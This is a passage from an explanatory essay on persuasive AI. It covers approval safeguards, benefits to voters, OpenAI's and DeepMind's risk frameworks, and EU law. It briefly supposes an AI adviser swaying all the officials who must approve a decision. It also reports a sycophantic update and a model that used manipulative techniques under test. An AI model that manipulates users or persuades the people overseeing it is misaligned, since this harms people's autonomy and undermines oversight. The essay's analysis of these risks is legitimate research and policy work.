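Requiring approval from five officials blocks a persuader that succeeds half the time in almost every case, but rarely blocks one that succeeds 99% of the time. The table assumes that the officials decide independently. If all five take advice from the same AI, a persuader that succeeds half the time might win them all over together, and requiring five approvals would then be little safer than requiring one. Keeping some advisers, human or AI, separate from the main system may therefore matter more than training officials to resist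 clever arguments.

So the sceptics' case is strong when the persuader is a stranger or a campaign, even if AI becomes considerably more persuasive. It is much weaker when the persuader is a trusted assistant that a whole organisation depends on, a situation no experiment has tested.

### What people could gain

The same abilities can inform people. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues found that about 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. In experiments with 2,858 people, those who researched political issues with AI gained about as much accurate knowledge as those who searched the web. Simon adds that persuasive AI could help people quit smoking or abandon harmful conspiracy theories.

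Cheap advocacy by AI might also help people who can't afford human advocates. In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes Hackenburg and colleagues, who suggest that AI could help public defenders, people who represent themselves in court, small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. They also warn that it could instead lead to "a consolidation of influence among already-powerful actors".

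Which of these happens depends partly on the setting. A judge has to listen to both sides, so a tenant with a good AI-written argument gains a great deal against a landlord's lawyer. In a public campaign nobody has to listen, and the side with more money can still buy more attention.

### What AI developers check before release

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks they test for. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reduced the list to three and left persuasion out.

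OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Another researcher, speaking anonymously, found it reasonable because persuasion is vaguer than a risk such as chemical weapons and hard to test before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had not even become one of the framework's research categories, which cover risks that need more study.

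Usage rules can deter a campaign that depends on OpenAI's service. But they don't address open models, which anyone can run privately, or influence that OpenAI's training produces by accident, as with the sycophantic update.

OpenAI has since included persuasion in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, available by May 2026. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of risk, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a new model coming close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity.

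In contrast to OpenAI's 2025 decision, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, plausibly causing severe harm. In November 2025, the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

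In March 2026, Google DeepMind published tests with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The model used manipulative methods when researchers told it to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used those methods did not reliably predict how well it persuaded people. Developers therefore need to measure changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, because counting manipulative sentences in transcripts isn't enough to judge the danger.

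### What European law covers

The four areas in OpenAI's newer framework match the four main risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. The code's description of harmful manipulation includes influence on large populations and on important decision-makers, especially through long conversations in which people can't detect the influence. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

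Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned companies from offering or using AI that distorts people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploits people's age, disability or poverty. It can apply even if the company didn't intend the effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

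These conditions fit an AI that talks a lonely pensioner out of their savings, but they fit political persuasion less well. A chatbot that gives voters true but one-sided arguments for the tram is probably legal, because it deceives nobody directly and the harm to any one voter is small.

Feeds come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must explain the main factors in their rankings, offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and assess and reduce risks to elections and wellbeing. The X experiment suggests that the choice of another feed may do little for people who have already used an algorithmic feed.

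The duty to reduce risks could go further. In February 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive enough to break EU law.

The Digital Services Act was written for services that distribute other people's content, so it applies awkwardly to a chatbot that writes its own. Grok is easier to cover because it is part of X. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and extended an existing one to cover X's use of Grok's technology to rank posts. The new investigation began with sexualised images rather than persuasion, but one regulator is now examining a feed and a chatbot with the same owner.
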